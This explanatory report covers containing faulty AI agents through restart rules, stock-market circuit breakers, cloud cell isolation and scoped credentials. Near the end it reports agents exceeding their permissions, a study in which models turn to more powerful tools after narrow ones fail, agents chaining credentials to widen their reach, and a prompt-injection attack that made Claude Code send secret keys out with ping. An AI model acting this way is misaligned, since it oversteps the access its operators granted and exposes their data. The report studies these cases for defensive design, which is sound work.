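Leaving this recovery to another agent would be risky. Bilal and colleagues argue that agents with more power to make changes should have greater duties to reverse them. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults in networks and data centres, but much less complete evidence for agents that change those systems.

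### Who may restart the agent

As with caps, almost anyone may stop the agent, but only someone whose account the agent can't use may restart it. Coinbase leaves the restart to the account holder. Gulf News recommends that larger companies decide before any incident who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart. It notes that technical staff know how to disconnect a system, while business staff know what the interruption affects.

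OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company used when it restored limited internal access to a long-running model in July 2026. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session, not just single actions, and can pause it. The user then examines the session and can let the model continue if the alarm was false, which keeps mistaken pauses short. But a user who sees many false alarms may start to resume sessions without looking, as the testers did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

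Someone should also remove the cause before a restart. After the September run, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

The half-open state is useful here if a person judges the trial. A manager might check each of the agent's first five refunds, then let it run at two a minute for an hour before restoring the full rate. Restarting the agent must not reset its quota or set S back to zero. If it did, an agent with a fault that survived four restarts could issue 250 refunds, 50 before each of the five times the breaker tripped.

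### Services that depend on the agent

Some proposed laws would require a way to shut down whole AI systems. In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". Both bills were still proposals when IT Brew described them that autumn. California Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered experts to develop recommendations that include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models.

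These measures concern the companies that develop the models, so a business that runs a refund agent would still need its own breaker. Gulf News notes that a developer's switch also wouldn't stop copies of a model that other organisations run independently.

The main objection to shutting down an AI system is that other services may depend on it. IT Brew raises this objection about whole models, but it also applies to single agents. If a bank halts the agent that screens payments for fraud, it must either delay the payments or let them through unchecked. A circuit breaker that trips by mistake would cause the same harm with no benefit.

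A narrower halt reduces that harm. When the refund agent trips its breaker, the gateway can block refunds but allow order lookups, so customers can still find out where their parcels are. It can also halt one task and leave the others running. Halting one task isn't enough if the fault is in an instruction that all the tasks share, so a second trip in another task within the hour could halt refunds everywhere.

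The other remedy is a backup process. US banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, according to one unnamed source in the Hindustan Times account. It gives no results, so it is hard to say how well the backups would work.

Even a simple backup takes more people than a company may expect. At three refunds a minute, a 30-minute halt delays 90 customers. If an employee needs two minutes for each refund, keeping up takes six people. They need the right access and recent practice before the breaker trips.

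## What stock market trading halts show about automatic stops

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. A year later, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers that stop all share trading for a set time after a steep fall. They have redesigned the rules several times since, and this long public record shows how hard it is to calibrate an automatic stop.

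The Brady Report, the official inquiry into the 1987 crash, argued that chaos and system failure had in effect halted markets anyway, and that it was better to agree on the stops in advance. The exchanges intended a halt to give traders an "enhanced opportunity to assess information", according to the original rule, quoted in IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. Unlike the order checks that could have stopped Knight Capital, a market-wide halt also stops traders who have done nothing wrong.

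### The present US rules

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC gives three thresholds, shown here for an index that closed at 6,000:

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
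| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), a panel of exchanges advised by trading firms, describes how a halt begins and ends:

1. From 9:30 a.m., a central system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the thresholds.
2. When the index has fallen 7%, the system sends out a message, and each exchange halts the stocks listed on it.
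3. During the halt, traders can cancel orders, and many exchanges accept new ones but hold them in a queue.
4. After 15 minutes, the listing exchange reopens each stock with an auction that matches the waiting orders. If none match, it publishes a quote instead.
5. Other exchanges resume trading in a stock only when they have new price bands for it, which in effect means after the listing exchange has reopened it.

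Single stocks have their own limits, called price bands or "limit up-limit down". A stock can't trade more than a set percentage above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band and an average of $100, trades must stay between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band's width depends on the stock's price and whether it belongs to a major index, and some bands double for the last 25 minutes of the day.

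The two kinds of halt detect different faults because they use different reference prices. A stock that lost 4% every five minutes could fall 39% in an hour without leaving a 5% band, because the average would fall with it. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, so a slow slide across the whole market eventually triggers it.

### Thresholds that went out of date

The first circuit breakers halted trading for an hour when the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours when it fell 400. These were falls of 12% and 19% in 1988, but share prices rose and the triggers stayed the same. By late 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in January 1997.

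On 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered the first trading halt under the circuit breaker rules. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. This triggered a second halt, which closed the market for the day.

The first halt came after the Dow had fallen just 4.54%. SEC staff found that it had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little sign that the market was running out of buyers. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, said that "the markets were working efficiently" when the halts came. In the terms used for agents, this was a false trip. The Working Group reports a belief that selling after trading resumed may have increased because the two triggers were close together and the market might close early.

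In April 1998, the exchanges switched to percentages and set them much higher:

| Rules adopted | Triggers | Fall when adopted | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow | 12% and 19% | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow | 5.4% and 8.5% | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Percentages of the Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
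| 2012 | Percentages of the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The 1998 rules had the opposite problem on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when they failed to halt trading during a steep fall. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the Dow dropped about 9%, just short of the 10% trigger, and then rebounded within minutes. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

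An index also doesn't show how far individual securities fall. About 14% of securities fell by at least 10% from their price at 2:40, and some traded at one cent. The SEC approved a trial of single-stock halts the following month and replaced them with the current price bands under a plan it approved in May 2012. At the same time, it approved new market-wide rules that lowered the thresholds, recalculated them daily instead of quarterly, and extended the period they covered to 3:25 p.m.

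The single-stock bands also had problems on 24 August 2015, when they triggered roughly 1,300 pauses. Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday* describes how trading in stock index futures (contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date) also stopped several times. Afterwards, the company that calculates the S&P 500 began to use prices from all exchanges, which the Working Group thinks made the index a more accurate trigger in 2020. If a stock opens without a trade, exchanges now base its first band on the previous night's closing price instead of the midpoint of the opening quotes. In February 2020, they also stopped doubling the width of the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day.

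### The magnet effect

A halt can change behaviour before it happens. If traders expect trading to stop after a 7% fall, those who need to sell may rush to sell at 6%. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) summarizes an early theoretical argument, made by Subrahmanyam in 1994, that circuit breakers can make prices more volatile. Investors who have to trade and fear a halt will trade earlier, when fewer others are ready to take the opposite side. Suppose a pension fund must sell 100,000 shares today and plans to sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon. If it fears a halt, it sells them all in the morning, which moves the price further than two smaller sales would have.

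Chen, Petukhov and Wang reach a similar result without assuming that anyone is forced to trade at a particular time. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The market closes for the rest of the period if the share price falls to

(1 − α) × opening price

where α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07. In normal trading, the share price is an average of what each group thinks the share is worth, weighted by the group's wealth. Suppose optimists value it at $100 and own 80% of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $90. The price is then $98.

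Optimists usually borrow to buy more shares, which is safe only while they can sell quickly if the price drops. They can't sell once the market closes, so they must sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before then. The price at the closure therefore has to be low enough that pessimists will hold the shares, which is $90 in this simplified example. Investors know this and start to sell as the price nears the threshold, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile.

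The effect is larger when there are fewer pessimists. If pessimists owned 60% of the wealth, the normal price would be $94, and an approaching halt could lower it by $4 instead of $8.

Because of this, a designer who relies on data from a period without circuit breakers will underestimate how often the price would reach the threshold, and may choose one that is too tight. In the model, a tighter limit also has some benefit, because it makes very large daily price swings less likely, although it makes medium-sized ones more likely.

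In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that halts make investors worse off overall when they trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs. In another model, from *Circuit breakers and market runs*, a halt is useful if investors are selling only because they fear trouble later, but it blocks valuable trades if the trouble has already arrived, and a regulator may be unable to tell which is happening.

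Chen and his co-authors tested their predictions on trades from 2013 to 2020 in E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500. They measured how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the distance shrank, trading volume rose, further falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate.

The method has the advantage of using many days without a halt. But a market close to the threshold has just fallen sharply, and such markets are usually volatile anyway, so although the results fit the magnet effect, it is hard to be sure how much of the pattern the threshold caused.

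### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first day, 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, it fell from the first threshold to the second in seven minutes. It hit both again on 7 January, when the session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

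This is consistent with the magnet effect, but two days are too few to tell how far prices would have fallen without the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. It also points to the large share of individual investors in China, so the same rule might have worked differently elsewhere.

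*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits on prices was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt. The sample was small, and because the result concerns rising stocks, it is only indirect evidence about panic selling.

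The design made trouble likely even without a magnet effect. Chen told Vereckey that China needed wider thresholds than the US because its share prices normally move more, but China chose tighter ones. The two stages were also only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it as soon as trading resumed.

### The four US halts of March 2020

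The rules of 2012 went unused for almost seven years. Then fears about COVID-19 set off the 7% halt four times in ten days:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group compared the halt days with January 2020 and with the rest of the turbulent period from late February to the start of May. More than 9,000 stocks and funds halted on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as an ordinary opening auction in January. Quoted prices moved more from second to second than on other days, but after the reopening these movements fell to about the level of the surrounding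 weeks.

The Working Group concludes from this that the halts seem to have calmed the market and did no harm. It also finds no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and on the four halt days it fell past 7% but not as far as 13%.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, and it comes from exchanges assessing their own rules. A magnet effect only makes a halt more likely, so a few days on which the index stopped short of a threshold don't rule it out. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came after one second of trading. Only the 18 March halt followed a long approach to the threshold. Volatility also often subsides by itself, and nobody can observe how March 2020 would have gone without halts.

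The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also published a favourable study. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, describes an analysis of trades and quotes in stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. On average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders tended to hold back just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect. However, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

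Chen doubts that the halts were needed, which is consistent with the finding that they did no harm. He told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, so the market would probably have coped without them.

Halts in single stocks give a larger sample. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short interruptions on two major European exchanges. Trading slowed and volatility fell as prices neared the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. The results were the same whether the exchange published the threshold or kept it secret, although a magnet effect should be stronger when traders know the threshold.

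Findings also differ on how single-stock halts affect the rest of the market. In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) found that suspending a stock may not improve trading in that stock, but helps stop trouble from spreading to others when the market is falling. Moise (2023) found that US single-stock pauses during the COVID-19 crisis interfered with trading and fragmented the market.

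The evidence for a strong magnet effect comes mainly from cases where the next stage was near and would close the market for the day, as in China and perhaps in the US in 1997. The evidence against it comes mainly from short halts with an orderly reopening. This fits Chen's explanation, because investors have less to fear from being locked in for 15 minutes than until the next morning. But the samples are small, and no study here compares long and short halts directly.

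### What carries over to agents

The clearest lesson is to set thresholds relative to normal activity. Suppose a company halts its refund agent at 100 refunds an hour, when 40 is normal. If sales double, 80 becomes normal, and a fairly ordinary busy hour halts the agent, much as a modest fall in share prices halted trading in 1997. A threshold of 2.5 times the average for that hour over the past four weeks would rise to 200 automatically.

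A relative threshold can also drift. If a fault adds a few wrongful refunds each week, the average rises and the threshold rises with it, just as a stock's price band moves down when the price falls slowly. The company therefore still needs a fixed limit, such as a quota.

The choice of signal matters as well as the threshold. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, not just price changes. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests, based on a model, that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level. For a refund agent, the share of refunds with no returned item may be a better sign of a fault than the number of refunds, which also rises after a busy weekend.

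Automatic stops for agents can also become more severe in stages, as trading halts do, as long as the stages are far enough apart for someone to act between them. An agent limited to 10 refunds a minute, of up to $200 each, can pay out $2,000 a minute. If the first stage pauses it at $5,000 and the second shuts it down at $7,000, staff who restart it by mistake after the pause have one minute to notice before the shutdown. With the second stage at $15,000, they have five minutes, but the company risks another $8,000.

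A timed restart would not work for a faulty agent, because it would resume with the same fault. Exchanges can reopen after 15 minutes because traders have used the time to reconsider their orders. A company can still copy the orderly way exchanges reopen. If customers request three refunds a minute during a 15-minute halt, 45 are waiting at the end. Releasing them all at once would trip the cumulative breaker in the earlier example, which allows five a minute and halts the agent when the total excess passes 20. Releasing five a minute would clear the queue in about 23 minutes, even as new requests arrive, and staff could remove the wrongful ones first.

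A halt also has to reach every place where the agent can do the same thing. Stocks, options and futures trade on different exchanges, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that stopping one market sends traders to another. When stock trading halted on four days in March 2020, the main US futures exchange stopped trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during the delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades sent after the halts began. If a company stops its agent's card refunds, it should use the same automatic signal to stop store credit and bank transfers.

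Exchanges also test their halt messages four times a year, and the Working Group wants important trading firms to take part at least once. S&P 500 stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt in March 2020, which the Working Group attributes partly to practice.

The magnet effect is the lesson that depends most on human traders. It requires someone who knows a halt is near, expects to lose from it and can act before it happens. An AI agent that can see its remaining quota might likewise rush to issue its remaining refunds, but this is conjecture. The closest evidence is Clapham's finding that trading slowed before interruptions even where automated high-frequency trading was common, and those trading programs are very different from an agent built on a language model.

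The people around the agent could anticipate a halt. If staff know that refunds stop once the daily total reaches $20,000, they may push their own customers' cases through in the morning. The total would then reach the threshold sooner, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

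## How cloud providers use isolated cells to contain failures

A cell shares as little as possible with the rest of the service, which limits how far a fault can spread from the moment it starts. Trading halts and circuit breakers act only after something has gone wrong. Amazon has built cloud services from cells for more than a decade.

### Complete copies behind a thin router

If a service runs as one system, a bad software update or an overloaded database can affect every customer. A cell-based service runs several complete copies of the system, called cells, each with its own servers and data. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship.

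Suppose a company divides its 100,000 customers among ten cells. When a request arrives, a router reads the customer's number, looks up that customer's cell and forwards the request there. The cell handles the whole request without contacting any other cell. Separate administrative software, called the control plane, creates cells and assigns new customers to them.

If a failure stays inside one of N cells of equal size, then

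share of customers affected ≈ 1/N

With ten cells, a failure in one cell reaches about 10,000 customers, a tenth of the total. The company can also install each update in one cell first, so that staff can withdraw a faulty update before it reaches more than a tenth of customers. The share of money lost can be much larger than a tenth if the failed cell serves the biggest client.

Cells don't automatically reduce the average customer's downtime. If each of ten cells fails for one hour a year, every customer still loses one hour, the same as if a single shared system had failed for an hour. AWS argues that cells also fail less often and recover faster because they are small and well tested, but it gives no figures. Keeping failures small can still be worthwhile, because small failures are often easier to repair, as Atlassian's mass deletion showed.

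### Why cells have a maximum size

If a company with ten cells grows by enlarging them, each failure affects more customers. With a million customers, one failed cell would affect 100,000 of them. If the company instead caps each cell at 10,000 customers and adds cells as it grows, it ends up with 100 cells, and one failure still affects only 10,000 customers.

The cap also makes realistic testing possible. Large systems often fail in ways that smaller ones don't, for example when thousands of servers compete for the same database. Few companies can afford to simulate their entire traffic, but a company can load one cell until it breaks and then set the limit safely below that point. Each new cell has the same limit, so the company can grow without running any cell at an untested load.

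A cell must be large enough to serve the largest customer. If a cell can handle 10,000 requests a second and one customer sends 12,000, the company has to split that customer's data between cells. AWS recommends planning a second way to divide the data, such as by customer and project.

The router's method determines how many customers change cells when the company adds a cell. The simplest method divides the customer number by the number of cells and uses the remainder to choose a cell. Going from 10 cells to 11 then moves 10 out of every 11 customers. A common alternative assigns customers to tens of thousands of small groups and keeps a table of which cell holds each group. The company can then move only enough groups to fill the new cell.

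### Shuffle sharding

Even with cells, one customer whose requests crash servers can cause an outage for everyone else in the same cell. Shuffle sharding reduces this problem by giving each customer a different combination of servers. Amazon developed it for Route 53, which directs internet users to websites, because attackers often flood a single customer's address with traffic.

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses an example with eight servers. With four fixed pairs, a customer who crashes one pair takes down a quarter of all customers. But eight servers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs. Suppose 2,800 customers are spread evenly over those pairs, and one customer crashes servers 1 and 4. Then 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs use only working servers, and 2 × 6 = 12 pairs combine a crashed server with a working one, so only the 100 customers assigned to servers 1 and 4 lose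 both of their servers.

| Crashed servers in the pair | Pairs | Customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1,500 | No servers lost |
| One | 12 | 1,200 | One of their two servers is down |
| Both | 1 | 100, including the one at fault | Complete outage |

Fixed pairs would have left 700 customers with a complete outage. The 1,200 customers in the middle row avoid one only if their software tries the second server when the first fails. Their redirected requests raise the load on the six working servers by 29% if customers are equally busy, so the company needs spare capacity to prevent a second failure.

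A larger pool makes overlap much less likely:

| Servers in the pool | Servers per customer | Possible combinations | Combinations that share no server with the faulty customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 190 | 81% |
| 100 | 2 | 4,950 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 4 | 730 billion | 99.2% |

The last row shows Route 53's arrangement, which uses virtual servers that Amazon can move between machines. Amazon also makes sure that no two customers' domains share more than two of their four servers, so an attack that overwhelms all four of one domain's servers leaves every other customer's domains with at least two working servers each.

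Giving each customer more servers doesn't always help. If each customer uses four of eight servers, there are 70 possible combinations, but only one avoids all four of the faulty customer's servers.

The protection also weakens when several customers cause failures at once. With eight servers, two faulty customers on separate pairs disable four servers. Six of the 28 pairs then lose both servers, which cuts off 600 customers instead of 100. If ordinary requests from any customer can trigger the fault, shuffle sharding gives no protection.

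### Faults that reach every cell

The 1/N estimate applies only to failures that stay inside one cell. If a fraction q of failures hits every cell, the average failure affects

q + (1 − q)/N

of customers. Suppose one failure in 20 is of this kind, so q is 5%. The average failure then affects 14.5% of customers with ten cells, 6.0% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000. Beyond 100 cells, the company gains much more by removing common causes of failure than by adding cells.

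The router is the most obvious component that could cause every cell to fail at once, since every request passes through it. AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible and storing its routing table in memory so it can keep working if the control plane fails. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated lookup for each request only moves the problem to the lookup service. Other shared systems can be just as dangerous, such as a login system that every cell uses or the object-tracking system involved in the 2017 Amazon S3 outage.

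A change sent to every cell at once can make them all fail, even if they share no servers. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google rate-limits management operations in its data-centre networks so that they don't affect too many zones at the same time. A zone is one or more data centres that a provider keeps separate from the others in a region. The design also blocks control messages from leaving a zone, with few exceptions. If the system that updates network routes fails, border routers keep forwarding traffic.

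### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's quota system had no such delay. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's own report on the outage of 12 June 2025. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud are authorised and within their quotas. Each region had its own copy of the program and its own database. The fault spread as follows:

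1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and began installing it region by region. The faulty part of the code ran only when it met a particular kind of policy, and there was no such policy yet, so the gradual rollout revealed nothing.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database.
3. Google's software copied the change to every region within seconds, because customers' quotas apply worldwide.
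4. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40. Small regions recovered first. One of the largest took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs all contacted the database at once and overloaded it. They lacked random backoff, which spreads out retries. Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

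Google froze changes to Service Control as soon as the system recovered. It promised to send out global data in stages, keep new code switched off until staff enable it gradually, and add random backoff. These were plans at the time of the report, so they don't show what Google later completed.

Google also planned to let requests through when a quota check fails. That would have kept its cloud running in June, but it would be dangerous when the quota is meant to contain damage.

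### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, much of Cloudflare's network failed because of a limit on the size of a file. The file lists the traits, called features, that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's software generates a new version every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that had assumed the old permissions began to return duplicate entries, which enlarged the file. The program that handles customers' traffic accepted at most 200 features, although it normally used about 60. When the file exceeded 200, the program crashed instead of rejecting the new file and keeping the old one. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but growing from 60 features to over 200 would mean more than tripling.)

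Customers began to see errors at 11:28. The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database gradually, so some versions of the file were good and others were bad. The network recovered and failed again several times, and staff at first suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Shared login systems made the outage worse. Cloudflare's customer login page used the company's own test for telling people from bots. When the test failed, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings to work around the outage. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its staff from using the tools they needed.

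A second outage followed on 5 December, affecting 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), both outages followed a configuration change that the company sent to its whole network within seconds, whereas it released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that relevant teams now release configuration in stages too, with automatic rollback if monitoring finds a problem. If a program can't read a new configuration file, it uses the last good one. If the bot detector has no good file, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare has also begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first.

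Cloudflare created backup ways to log in to 18 key services in an emergency and practised using them with more than 200 employees. It says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The claim is plausible but rests on the company's own account.

### Slack's move to cells

The messaging company Slack moved its most important services to cells after a network fault on 30 June 2021. A link between one Amazon zone and several others failed intermittently for 48 minutes, and again for nine minutes that evening. Slack had spread its servers over several zones so that the loss of one wouldn't matter, but users still saw errors.

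Spreading services across zones was part of the problem, because one user's request could lead to hundreds of calls between Slack's internal services, and those calls crossed zones freely. If a request makes just ten calls, each to one of three zones at random, it has only a (2/3)¹⁰ = 1.7% chance of avoiding the bad zone. Slack's software tried to stop using servers that didn't respond, but it had to record some failures first.

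Slack made each zone a cell, in which services call only other services in the same zone. Engineers can take a faulty zone out of use by sending users' requests to other zones, which they call draining. They had considered programming every service to avoid a faulty zone, but Slack's services used four programming languages and several ways of finding each other.

These cells divide traffic by zone, while Amazon's divide it by customer. Some services can't be confined to a zone. The main database is probably one of them, since only one server at a time can accept changes to a given part of the data.

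The migration took about a year and a half. Slack reports that an order to drain a zone now takes effect in seconds, that requests in progress can finish, and that engineers can send as little as 1% of traffic back to a repaired zone to test it. If staff had taken ten minutes to identify the bad zone in 2021 and five to drain it, the first disruption would have lasted 15 minutes instead of 48. But Slack doesn't publish the project's cost or compare error rates before and after, so the benefit to users is hard to measure.

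Draining also needs spare capacity. If Slack drains one of three equally busy zones, the load on each of the other two rises by 50%. Each zone can therefore use at most two-thirds of its capacity in normal times.

### What cells cost

Cells need more idle capacity than a single pool, even if they never take over each other's traffic. Suppose each of ten cells needs 100 servers on average, and its demand varies with a standard deviation of 10. If the provider keeps three standard deviations in reserve, each cell needs 30 spare servers, for a total of 300. In one shared pool, busy and quiet groups of customers partly cancel out, so the standard deviation is 10 × √10 ≈ 32 and the provider needs only about 95 spare servers. Pooling saves less if all customers are busy at the same time, as shoppers are before a holiday.

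Questions that involve all customers become harder to answer. To calculate total sales, the company has to query all ten cells, wait for the slowest one, and combine the results. If each cell replies promptly 99% of the time, all ten will reply promptly 90% of the time, but with 100 cells this falls to 37%. Direct calls between cells could let faults spread from one to another, so AWS advises sending those calls back through the router.

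Staff also have more systems to run. They need automated updates, and they need to monitor each cell separately because a complete failure in one of 100 cells barely changes the average error rate. They also need a safe way to move a customer who outgrows a cell. The software has to copy the customer's data, make the new copy the official one, redirect requests to it and only then delete the original.

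Some of these costs can be offset. The delivery company DoorDash paid less to send data between zones when it adopted cells, according to an article reposted on downes.ca. AWS notes that some customers will pay extra for their own cell. A company with 30 servers can divide them among cells without buying 30 more, although it still has to build the router and keep some spare capacity in each cell. AWS recommends cells mainly for services where any interruption is very costly, and says they won't suit every workload.

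## Dividing an agent's reach among accounts, tenants and regions

A faulty agent can damage every cell of a service if its credential works in all of them. A company can prevent this by replacing the agent with several copies that run separately, each with a credential for only one tenant, region or cloud account. A tenant is a customer whose data the provider keeps apart from other customers' data on a shared system. A cloud account is a set of systems at a cloud provider with its own permissions and bills.

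Suppose a payments company's refund agent serves 40 merchants, each with a refund balance of $8,000. Limiting a credential to one merchant instead of all 40 reduces the amount at risk from $320,000 to $8,000.

### How much access agents have

Surveys suggest that most companies give agents more access than the agents need. In December 2025, a market research firm interviewed 205 security and infrastructure managers for Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), and 70% said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Among organisations whose AI had too much access, 76% reported or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed.

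Teleport sells access controls, and the comparison doesn't show that broad access caused the incidents. If the two groups followed the 70% split, the lower figure rests on only about 60 organisations. Managers may also be more likely to judge access too broad after an incident. Companies that use AI heavily may both grant more access and have more incidents. In the same survey, organisations confident in their AI had more than twice the incident rate of the others, and the confidence itself is unlikely to have caused incidents.

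Other vendor-backed surveys had similar results. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. In another survey, reported in Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026), 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access, but only a third of agents were limited to the access they needed.

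*SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them, or about 10%. Excess privileges were a problem before AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which the users and programs on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions.

Access that an agent doesn't need matters less if the agent doesn't use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models would avoid unnecessary access in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

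Yang and colleagues also made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. So an agent refused at a boundary may well try any broader credential it can find, and the company has to make sure there isn't one.

### Mapping what each credential can reach

The first step is to list every agent and its credentials. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends in IT Brew making such an inventory and then dividing the agents into small groups with limited access. The list also includes what each credential allows its holder to read, change, delete or run.

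The list has to include credentials that the agent can find by using the ones it already has. The refund agent might start with only two:

| Credential | Direct access | Further credential found there |
|---|---|---|
| Refund key (held by the agent) | Refunds for all 40 merchants | None |
| Settings key (held by the agent) | The company's settings files | A database password |
| Database password | Every merchant's orders and customers | A key for sending email |
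| Email key | Messages to every customer | None |

A review of only the first two rows would miss the agent's ability to change orders and email every customer. To find the agent's full reach, the company can add each credential it discovers to the list and check what that credential gives access to, until it finds no new ones. If 40 instances had separate refund keys but could all read the same settings files, each could still reach all 40 merchants' data.

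An agent can also extend its access without using a stored password. If it can create credentials or change permissions, it can give itself more access. If it can edit a script, it gains the access of whatever program runs the script. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread over several agents can combine. For example, if one agent can write to a folder of approved refunds and another pays whatever is in the folder, the first can in effect make payments.

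The map also needs to show how data can leave. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code in which instructions hidden in a code file directed the agent to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command for testing network connections. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it allowed `ping` automatically.

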